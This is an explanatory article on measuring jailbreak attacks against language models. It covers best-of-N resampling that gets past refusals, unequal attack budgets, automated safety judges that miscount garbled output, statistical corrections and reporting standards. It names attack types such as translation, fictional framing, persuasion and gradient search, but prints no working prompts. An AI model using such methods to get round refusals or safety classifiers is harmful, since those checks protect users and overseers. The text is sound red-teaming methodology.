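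The two teachers should be the best closed model and the best open model available on the same date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well over a year old when the paper by Kaunismaa and colleagues came out in January 2026. Comparing it with an open model from that month would test whether distilling an old closed model was still worthwhile. The answer would probably be no, but that wouldn't settle whether distilling Claude 4 Opus or its successors was worthwhile.

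Teachers from different developers differ in knowledge, style and much else, so even a fair open-teacher run changes more than one thing. The developer of a closed model could run a better control with a placebo teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses one to study whether students pick up a teacher's preference for a particular animal. The placebo starts from the same base model as the real teacher and gets the same kind of fine-tuning, but on documents unrelated to any animal. The student, prompts and training settings are identical. For distillation attacks, the equivalent would be a copy of the closed model that had never learned the subject. This would show whether the teacher's knowledge caused the gain, while the open-teacher run shows whether an attacker needed the closed model.

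Outside researchers can compare the closed model with an open teacher without using hazardous material. On the 20 harmless chemistry tasks, the attack raised Llama's score from 0.81 to 1.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.75 without a jailbreak, so the attack closed about 31% of the gap between the two models (the PGR). That is close enough to the 38.8% on the hazardous tasks to make the harmless ones a plausible substitute, and researchers could run the comparison on them first.

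## 2026: Repeated sampling, unequal budgets and judge errors

Comparing two teachers is unfair if one gets six attempts at tuning and the other gets one. Jailbreak studies often compare methods with a much larger gap in attempts. The number of attempts matters because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a refused request may get an answer when it is sent again.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them, partly because some attacks get many more tries than others. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities validly.

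### What a success rate estimates

A success rate is calculated from a sample, so readers need to know what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity being estimated with a three-part threat model. The success criterion is the standard an ideal expert would use to decide which responses count as successes. The distribution of requests is the wider population that the test requests are supposed to represent. The conditions cover what the attacker can see and change, and the attacker's budget, including the number of tries.

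An evaluator uses a judge in place of the ideal expert and a list of requests in place of the whole population. If two attacks get different numbers of tries, their success rates estimate different quantities, and even a perfect judge wouldn't make them comparable. If the conditions match but the judge or the list is poor, the quantities are comparable but the measured rates don't estimate them accurately.

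The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used are an example of a poor list. Ten concern political activities, and they reported success rates above 0.80 in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI banned such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against the policy that was probably in force at the time, and found that one request clearly called for a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only ask whether the model can do something, so a reply of "yes" with a request for details might count as a jailbreak.

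A list like this also makes it hard to compare subjects. If the political requests are mild and the requests about crime are severe, a higher success rate on politics doesn't show that the model is weaker there.

### 392 tries against one

The clearest case of mismatched conditions comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for the automated text search of Zou and colleagues.

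Their method drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The text search ran for 500 steps, and the judge evaluated one response to the final text.

To see how much the extra tries could matter, suppose that each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

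1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that 392 tries all fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once on that request. A method with this 1% rate on every request would therefore score above the reported 0.89.

This doesn't show that the text search is the better attack, because its single response came after 500 steps of optimization, which also took computing. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the texts the search produced along the way and counting a request as a success if any of them works. That would equalize the number of responses but not the amount of computing.

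They also tested whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests with every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 for almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for a success in 49 tries. So most of the apparent effect of the settings came from combining more random sampling with many tries.

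### Why the one-shot average isn't enough

An evaluator can't fix a mismatched comparison by putting the average one-shot rate into the formula, because the formula applies to a single request. The two invented sets of 100 requests below each have a one-shot success rate of 10%.

| Requests | One try | At least one of 5 | At least one of 50 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds on 10% of tries | 10% | 41% | 99.5% | 0.001% |
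| Ten always succeed, 90 never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average success rate per try, repeated tries help most when all the requests are equally difficult. If difficulty varies, some tries are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or never will. The average therefore sets an upper limit on the any-of-K rate but gives little indication of how far below that limit the rate will fall.

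The last column uses a stricter rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a request as a success only if every try succeeds. That rule is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is. Counting a request as a success if any try succeeds suits an attacker who can tolerate failures, but it assumes that the attacker can recognize the good response. Someone who asks for a procedure they don't understand may get 49 wrong answers and one right one, and have no way to tell which is right.

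Because requests vary, which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of tries, so a comparison needs to state that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests. On one try, a model trained to write jailbreaks did better than an attack that makes random changes to the spelling. The spelling attack had overtaken it by 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

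Running 1,000 tries on every request is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the result from fewer. Measuring each request's success rate in, say, 100 tries and putting it into the formula gives results that are too low. A request that succeeds once in 500 tries on average has an 82% chance of no success in the first 100. If that happens, the formula gives it a zero chance of success in 1,000 tries, when the real chance of at least one success is 86%. For the spelling attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted 77.2% instead of 92.6%.

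Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the observed counts. If R(n) is the success rate measured with n tries, their prediction for a larger number N is

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

The fitted parameter α is larger when few requests have success probabilities close to zero. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that failures will fall from 30% to 30% × 0.1^0.3, or 15%, after 1,000 tries, for a success rate of 85%. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the formula's predictions from 100 tries were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The "true" rates in this test came from the same automated judges, so the formula predicts what the judge will count,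 including its mistakes.

The number of tries should reflect how many an attacker could make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) and *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both give account suspensions as a reason for leaving out some or all commercial models. Thousands of tries may be unrealistic against a provider that suspends accounts quickly, but nobody limits tries on an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

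Tries can also be spread over several versions of an attack, so evaluators need to state whether they report the best version or all versions combined. Suppose one prompt template works on half of the requests and a second works on the other half. The best single template has a success rate of 50%, while the two together have 100%. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two well-known papers both call their measure "Top-1", but in one it is success with the best single template and in the other it is success with any template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found for two attacks that the best single configuration failed on requests where other configurations of the same attack succeeded. A developer who blocks only the best configuration would leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

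### Asking again without an attack

If an attack gets 50 tries, the unchanged request should get 50 as well. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with the 160 requests of Chu and colleagues, at a very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88%, give or take 4 points, with about the same number of tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

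The original study tried each unchanged request once, and 31% succeeded. The best jailbreak's success rate is 57 points higher than that, but 5 points higher than the baseline that repeats unchanged requests up to 50 times. Most of the other jailbreaks do worse than the 50-try baseline.

Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different judge from the original study, although they expect the two to agree in most cases. The change of judge matters a good deal for a difference of 5 points but much less for one of 20 or more. Many of the requests were also harmless, so the 83% is stronger evidence that the comparison is weak than that the model is dangerous.

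In a later replication, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues used more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one try per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 tries, it was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions for scoring how specific and convincing an answer is. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated a rate of about 42%, but without a formal definition of success.

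Under the strictest of the three judges, the best of the eight jailbreaks in the same paper succeeded on 30% of the requests to this model. So 100 tries without a jailbreak succeeded on more requests than any of the eight. This comparison is also unequal, but it favours the baseline, because the jailbreaks had only one to 25 tries. It shows that a one-try baseline of 0% was badly misleading about how firmly the model refused.

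The paper's main experiment also covered Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Type of attack | Responses per request | Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
| Rewriting guided by a second model | up to 9 | 91.3 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the target itself | up to 25 | 88.0 | 22.7 |
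| Fictional framing | 1 | 66.0 | 37.3 |
| Text search using gradients | 1 | 66.0 | 26.7 |
| Text search by trial and selection | 1 | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| Examples of compliance | 1 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Unchanged request | 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 |

Under the stricter judge, unchanged requests succeeded only on Vicuna, which answered 24% of them. The gradient search succeeded on 34% of requests to that model, a gain of 10 points, or five requests out of 50. The standard error of such a difference is about 9 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The translation attack succeeded on 6%, 18 points worse than the unchanged requests.

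Nguyen and colleagues then changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. Originally, the fictional framing had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rewriting had up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When both had up to five, the fictional framing succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%, so the fictional framing went from trailing by 32 points to leading by 50.

The new budgets also cut rewriting from five separate searches, each with its own starting point, to one. The fall to 16% may therefore come from having fewer starting points as well as fewer tries. The rise of the fictional framing to 66% is easier to interpret. If every request had succeeded on 32% of tries, five tries would have given 85%, so the lower observed figure suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

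The revised budgets still matched only in the number of responses from the target. Rewriting also needs model calls to revise the prompt and check the result, and a gradient search needs a lot of computation before the target gives its final answer. No single unit of effort is correct, because an attacker who pays per query, one who rents processors and one who worries about suspension would each measure it differently. A success rate is therefore most useful when reported with the number of target responses and the other main resources used.

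Two of the three models in this study date from 2023, and all three are small. The researchers didn't repeat the complete experiment or test any difference for statistical significance. With 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The largest differences are far too big to be sampling noise, but a gap of a few points doesn't show which attack is better. The language model that acted as the strict judge also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided one of the rewriting attacks, which may have given those attacks an advantage. The paper is good evidence that the ranking of attacks depends on budgets and judges, but it is not a good guide to which jailbreak works best on a current model.

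### How judge errors create differences

The translation attack had the highest success rate when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and the lowest under the stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's final responses to the attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the first measure counts them as successes even though they don't answer the request.

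A small formula shows how a judge's errors affect a success rate. Let α be the true one-shot success rate (it has no connection with the α in the prediction formula). The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The judge can report a success in two ways. The response may be a real success that the judge recognizes, which happens with probability TPR × α, or a failure that the judge gets wrong, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − α). Therefore

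expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, an attack truly succeeds on half of the requests to each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | First system | Second system |
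|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

The judge is lenient with the first system and stricter with the second, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with a similar problem in real models, where two judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

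The formula also applies to an attack's gain. If the judge has the same error rates with and without the attack, subtracting the rate without the attack removes the constant part of the error, and the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by TPR − FPR. Both columns of the table have a TPR − FPR of 0.60, so a true gain of 40 points would appear as 24, and a true gain of zero would still appear as zero.

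Judge errors can make an ineffective attack appear to work if the error rates differ between the attack and control conditions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests with or without an attack, and the judge recognizes 90% of them. Without the attack, the other responses are ordinary refusals, and the judge mislabels 2% of them as harmful. With the attack, the other responses are garbled text, and the judge mislabels 30% of them. The measured rate of harmful answers then rises by 25 points, from about 11% to 36%, although the true rate is unchanged. Attacks that confuse the target model are especially likely to cause this problem, because they make it produce text unlike the examples on which developers test their judges.

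For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers attacked four open models, used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge to find responses it scored as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 78% of these apparent successes were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, which doesn't match its counts.) People labelled a response harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the content was wrong, so the share of useful answers was probably below 22%.

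They then tested four other judges on a balanced subset. Accuracy varied between attacks and between target models, and the paper describes the average as only slightly better than a coin flip. This overstates how bad judges are in general, because one judge had already labelled every response in the set as harmful, which excludes the ordinary refusals that are easy to classify. The 78% also depends on how many responses came from each attack, and one of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request.

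However, these difficult responses are the ones that matter when an attack gets many tries, because one false success is enough to count the request as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries, even if the model never complied. After 392 tries the figure is 98%, the same as for an attack that really works on 1% of tries.

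In practice, a judge's mistakes aren't independent. It may accept every garbled response to one request and none to another, in which case false successes accumulate more slowly. But a judge tested on single responses still needs a separate test for picking the best of hundreds. Judge errors can affect the resampling baselines too. A temperature of 2.0 produces a lot of incoherent text, and even at 0.8, Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent responses containing words from the request. Matching the number of tries gives the judge equally many opportunities to record a false success for the attack and the baseline, but its error rate per try may differ between them. To estimate and correct for judge errors, evaluators need human labels from each condition.

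### An attacker before and after training

Giving an attack and the plain request the same number of tries, and scoring both with a sound judge, shows how much the attack adds. When the attacker is itself a trained model, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training. Chen and colleagues included an untrained control to measure that. Their attacker is a small language model that replaces a few words in a request. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding changes that reduced a safety classifier's confidence in the correct label. The control skips this training but uses the same search procedure to choose which words to replace and which replacements to keep.

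They report the share of responses that a judge still considers safe, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The table converts these shares into attack success rates in percent. The standard errors are for the trained attacker. The existing attack uses another model to rewrite the request.

| Judge | Target | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training | Standard error | Existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
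| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 88.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 2.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 7B | 14.7 | 19.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.5 | 58.0 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 60.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | GPT-5.4 mini | 15.6 | 16.0 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

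Training helped in all six settings, but only one gain is clearly larger than the noise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo under OpenAI's judge, the share of safe responses fell from 61.5% to 42.0%. The untrained attacker used more queries on average, so a smaller budget can't explain why it did worse. For GPT-5.4 mini under the same judge, the share fell from 84.4% to 84.0%, a drop of about a tenth of the standard error. All six differences point the same way, which is some evidence of a small benefit, but the settings aren't independent because they share one trained attacker and one set of requests.

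The trained and untrained attackers both beat the existing one in the same four of the six settings. Their advantage must therefore come from something they share, most likely the search procedure. A paper without the untrained control could have credited that advantage to reinforcement learning.

The choice of judge also reversed a result. On GPT-5.4 mini, the existing attack was 15 points ahead of the trained attacker under Llama Guard and 13 points behind it under OpenAI's judge. The trained attacker trailed under Llama Guard on this model even though Llama Guard had provided its reward during training.

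The table has no row for unaltered requests, and the untrained attacker's results can't substitute for one. Its 84.5% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo could mean that almost any change of wording gets past the model's refusals, or that the model would have answered most of the requests anyway. Running the unaltered requests with the same number of tries would distinguish these possibilities. The untrained attacker's gain over that baseline would then show how much the search adds to repetition, and the trained attacker's further gain would show how much learning adds to the search.

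### When one success is enough

Much red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) doesn't aim to measure a rate. A developer may only want to know whether a model can be made to reveal a particular kind of information, and one confirmed example is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use, which they call a kind of "existence proof", and limit their argument to rates that people might compare.

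For this purpose, giving the attacker 10,000 tries helps the tester, and the attack need not be limited to as many tries as a rival method. Judge errors are also easier to handle, since a person can read the one response that matters. The tester still needs to confirm that the response breaks the rule in question. To attribute the response to a particular attack, the tester also has to check that the plain request doesn't get the same answer after as many tries.

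Failing to find an example proves much less than finding one. If 1,000 independent tries on a request all fail, its success probability could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and a different attack might succeed at once. If the developer fixes the problem and then claims that the model fails this way less often, the claim requires failure rates from before and after the fix, measured with the same requests, number of tries and standard of judging. One example from before the fix isn't enough.

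## By late 2026: How to report a gain so that others can believe it

Even if an attack and its baseline get the same requests, the same number of tries and an equally accurate judge, one can come out ahead by luck. Readers therefore need to know how precisely a gain was measured, and need enough detail about the experiment to check it.

### Comparing methods request by request

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack and a baseline on the same 50 requests. The baseline succeeds on 25 and the attack on 31, a gain of 12 percentage points. Both succeed on 21 and both fail on 15, so these 36 requests don't favour either method. Of the other 14, the attack alone succeeds on 10 and the baseline alone on 4.

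The exact McNemar test uses only those 14 requests. If the two methods were equally good, each request would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then happen about 18% of the time (p ≈ 0.18), so chance could easily have produced this result.

An interval is more informative because it shows how large the gain could be. Let b be the number of requests on which only the attack succeeds, c the number on which only the baseline does, and n the total. The gain is d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

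√[((b + c)/n − d²) / n] = √[(14/50 − 0.12²) / 50] ≈ 0.073

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2 to 26 points. The attack could be anywhere from slightly worse than the baseline to far better, so a paper would be wrong to report either "no gain" or an advance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. If the evaluator treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the interval would run from −7 to 31. Pairing usually narrows the interval because both methods tend to succeed on the same easy requests, and it requires no extra testing.

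A paper that gives only the totals, 25 and 31 out of 50, leaves out the overlap, and readers can't do the test without it. The same totals fit all of these cases:

| Only the attack succeeds | Only the baseline succeeds | Approximate 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 to 21 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | −2 to 26 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 19 | −14 to 38 | 0.45 |

The intervals are approximate because they assume, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), that the average of many results follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against that assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include many jailbreak tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

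The problem is worst near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the attack never works. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which are just as easy to compute. For 0 successes in 50 requests, the Wilson interval is 0% to about 7%.

An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many requests a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula comes to

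n ≈ 7.85 × V / d²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single request. In the example, V is 14/50 − 0.12², or 0.27, and detecting a gain of 12 points takes about 145 requests. If the two methods still disagreed on 28% of requests, detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 870.

### Where the noise comes from

The gain would have been different with another list of requests or in a second run with the same list. Each source of variation needs its own kind of repetition.

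| Source of variation | Repetition that measures or reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which requests are on the list | More requests |
| The randomness of the target's responses | More responses per request, averaged |
| Random choices in training or searching | The whole training run or search again, with new seeds |
| The judge | Judging the same responses again, and human labels |

Evaluators often repeat only the responses, because that is the easiest thing to repeat. Miller shows why it isn't enough. If an evaluator draws K responses to each of n requests and averages them, the variance of the measured one-shot success rate is

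(variance between requests + average variance within a request / K) / n

Increasing K reduces only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the requests' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between requests is 1/12 and the average variance within a request is 1/6. The table applies these values to tests of different sizes.

| Requests | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
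|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

Using 150 requests once each is as precise as using 50 requests an unlimited number of times. Collecting extra responses to each request is still useful when requests are scarce, for example because experts have to write them.

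The first term matters only when the claim extends beyond those 50 requests, as it does in most papers. The formula then assumes that the requests are independent random draws from a wider population. Real lists don't meet this assumption. The 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* come from a subset that earlier researchers selected to avoid near-duplicates, yet three are essentially the same request. For related questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which treats each group of them as partly a single observation. On one reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error.

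Some evaluators avoid random responses by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false test, a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more responses can no longer reduce the noise. A temperature of zero may not remove all the randomness either, since *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists differences between hardware runs as another source of variation.

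If the attack involves training, the evaluator has to repeat the training, because responses from one trained model can't show the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured. If the attack searches for a prompt, the evaluator has to repeat the search, because a hundred responses to one prompt it found still count as only one trial of the search.

Judging the same responses twice shows whether a judge is consistent. A judge that accepts every garbled response is perfectly consistent, so only a comparison with human labels can reveal the error.

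### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, a simple formula gives an estimate of the true one-shot success rate, α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

TPR and FPR are again the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Statisticians published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

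In the earlier example of an attack that only produced garbled text, the measured rate rose from 10.8% to 36% although the true rate stayed at 10%. The judge's TPR was 0.90 in both conditions, while its FPR was 0.02 on ordinary refusals and 0.30 on garbled text. The correction removes the false gain:

- Without the attack: (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.10
- With the attack: (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10

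This correction works only if the judge's error rates are measured separately for each condition. If the evaluator measured them on ordinary refusals and used them for both conditions, the corrected rate under attack would be (0.36 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 39%, and the false gain would grow from 25 points to 29. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changes with both the attack and the target model, so each combination needs its own human labels.

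The correction also makes the result less precise. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that accounts for both the test and the human-labelled sample. Suppose an evaluator runs the judge on 200 responses to the attack and estimates its error rates from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. The standard error is 3.4 points for the measured 36% but 8.9 points for the corrected 10%, so the true rate could be anything from 0 to about 27%. Judging an unlimited number of responses would reduce the corrected rate's standard error only to 6.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false positive rate.

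When real successes are rare, people should therefore spend most of their labelling time on failures. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 responses of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction becomes less stable as TPR approaches FPR. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of 3 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 30 points in the corrected one. The result can fall below 0% or above 100%. If TPR and FPR are equal, the formula divides by zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information, so the measurement needs a better judge or people to read the responses.

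*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a correction that requires less labeling. People label only the responses that the judge counted as successes, so they don't have to read thousands of refusals. The evaluator then multiplies the success rate by the share that are real. In the example above, a quarter of the apparent successes under attack are real, which gives 9%. This is slightly below the true 10% because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed, but it is often good enough as a conservative estimate.

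A developer with a fixed safety limit can adjust the limit instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the true rate of harmful answers must stay below 5%, the limit for the judged rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × 0.05. This limit is 6.4% with the error rates for ordinary refusals and 33% with the error rates for garbled text. The adjusted limit still needs a margin for uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

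All these corrections apply to a single response per request. If success means getting at least one good response out of 50, people need to label the outcome for the whole request instead.

### Choices that inflate a gain

A confidence interval doesn't account for the choices a researcher made before calculating it. Probably the most common such choice is to tune the attack for weeks but run the baseline with its default settings. Researchers can avoid this problem by trying the same number of variants of each on the same practice requests, and reporting that number. Even a baseline that sends the original request can be varied, for example by changing the temperature or plainly rewording the request.

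Choosing the best variant of an attack by its score on the test requests can show a gain where none exists. Suppose 20 variants all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, but only about 50% on new requests. Variants tested on the same requests usually have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Researchers should choose the variant on practice requests and then run it once on the test set. If they have already tested all 20 on the test set, they can at least publish all 20 scores.

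Picking the strongest of several baselines by their test-set scores tends to overstate that baseline's performance, so the reported gain is, if anything, too small.

Leaving out crashed runs can make a loss look like a gain. If an attack crashes on 20 of 100 requests and succeeds on 48 of the other 80, its success rate is 60% when the crashes are left out and 48% when they count as failures. Against a baseline of 50%, that is the difference between a gain of 10 points and a loss of 2. Every request that entered the test should stay in the total, unless it failed for a reason unrelated to the method, such as a power cut. An account suspension counts as a failure of the attack if a real attacker would face it too. Researchers should set the rules for retrying failed runs in advance and apply the same rules to both methods.

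Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search. If the same judge then scores the final responses, the search may only have found text that the judge scores incorrectly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final score where possible, and otherwise disclosing that the same judge was used for both.

### What to report

The table shows the minimum that readers need to check a gain. It is filled in for the example with 50 requests, and all entries are invented.

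| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | A useful answer by a published rubric, in at least one of 25 responses |
| Score in every condition | Unchanged request once, 6 of 50; unchanged request 25 times, 25 of 50; existing attack, 22 of 50; new attack, 31 of 50 |
| Gain over the strongest baseline | 12 points (95% interval −2 to 26; exact McNemar p = 0.18) |
| Budget per request | New attack: 25 target responses and 30 calls to a helper model, $1.40. Strongest baseline: 25 target responses, $0.50 |
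| Computing before the test | 12 GPU hours to train the attacker |
| Versions and dates | Target released 1 September 2026 and queried 5 October 2026; exact versions of the helper model and judge |
| Judge validation | TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.04 with the attack, 0.94 and 0.02 with the baseline, from 150 human-labelled outcomes each; corrected gain 11.6 points |
| Tuning | Six variants of each method on 40 other requests |
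| Repeated runs | Two more complete runs, with gains of 6 and 14 points |
| Failed runs | Two crashes with the attack, both counted as failures |
| Null results | Second target: 3 of 50 with the attack, 4 of 50 with the baseline |

A reader who saw only the first and last scores in the second row, 6 and 31 out of 50, would think the attack gains 50 points. The attack spends $1.40 on each request, which would buy the baseline 70 responses instead of 25. With that many responses, the remaining gain of 12 points might disappear. The null result on the second target suggests that the attack may not work on other models.

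### What authors are asked for, and what they provide

Under an author checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should include error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. Authors should say which variation the error bars capture, such as the random starting point of training, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviation or standard error. They may use bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate if they say so. In the example with 50 requests, such a bar would run from about 5 to 19 points and look safely above zero, although the 95% interval includes zero.

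The checklist is general, and an author could satisfy it with a precise comparison against a useless baseline. The appendix to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* is more specific. For an attack with five responses per request, it asks authors to test the unchanged request both once and five times. It also asks them to keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, and to count calls to the target, helper models and judge separately. For human labels, it asks them to report how they chose the responses, whether the labellers knew which attack produced each one, and how disagreements were settled.

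Papers often fall well short of this. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions of the success rate are frequently ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation. They also found that papers rarely assess how accurate the judge is on each target model, let alone report it. Other researchers usually can't correct the comparison afterwards unless the original authors kept very detailed records, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

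Nguyen and colleagues say that they fell short too, because they ran the complete experiment only once and did not validate their main judge. Validating a judge and repeating every run can take more resources than the original experiment, so a small team may have to test fewer attacks. A paper that ranks attacks is more useful if it measures five well than if it includes 20 whose order could be noise.

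### What authors can withhold

A complete record of a successful attack may contain working jailbreaks and dangerous instructions. Nguyen and colleagues say that authors should preserve what auditors need while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, which leaves open what counts as appropriate handling.

Readers can check the arithmetic without seeing the dangerous text. A file that lists an arbitrary ID number for each request and a 1 or 0 for its result under each condition is enough to recalculate the gain, its interval and the McNemar test. Authors can also publish the budgets, the judge's error rates and the number of variants they tried. Readers need the baseline's settings to judge whether the comparison was fair, and authors seldom have a good reason to withhold them, since sending an unchanged request 25 times is not a sensitive method.

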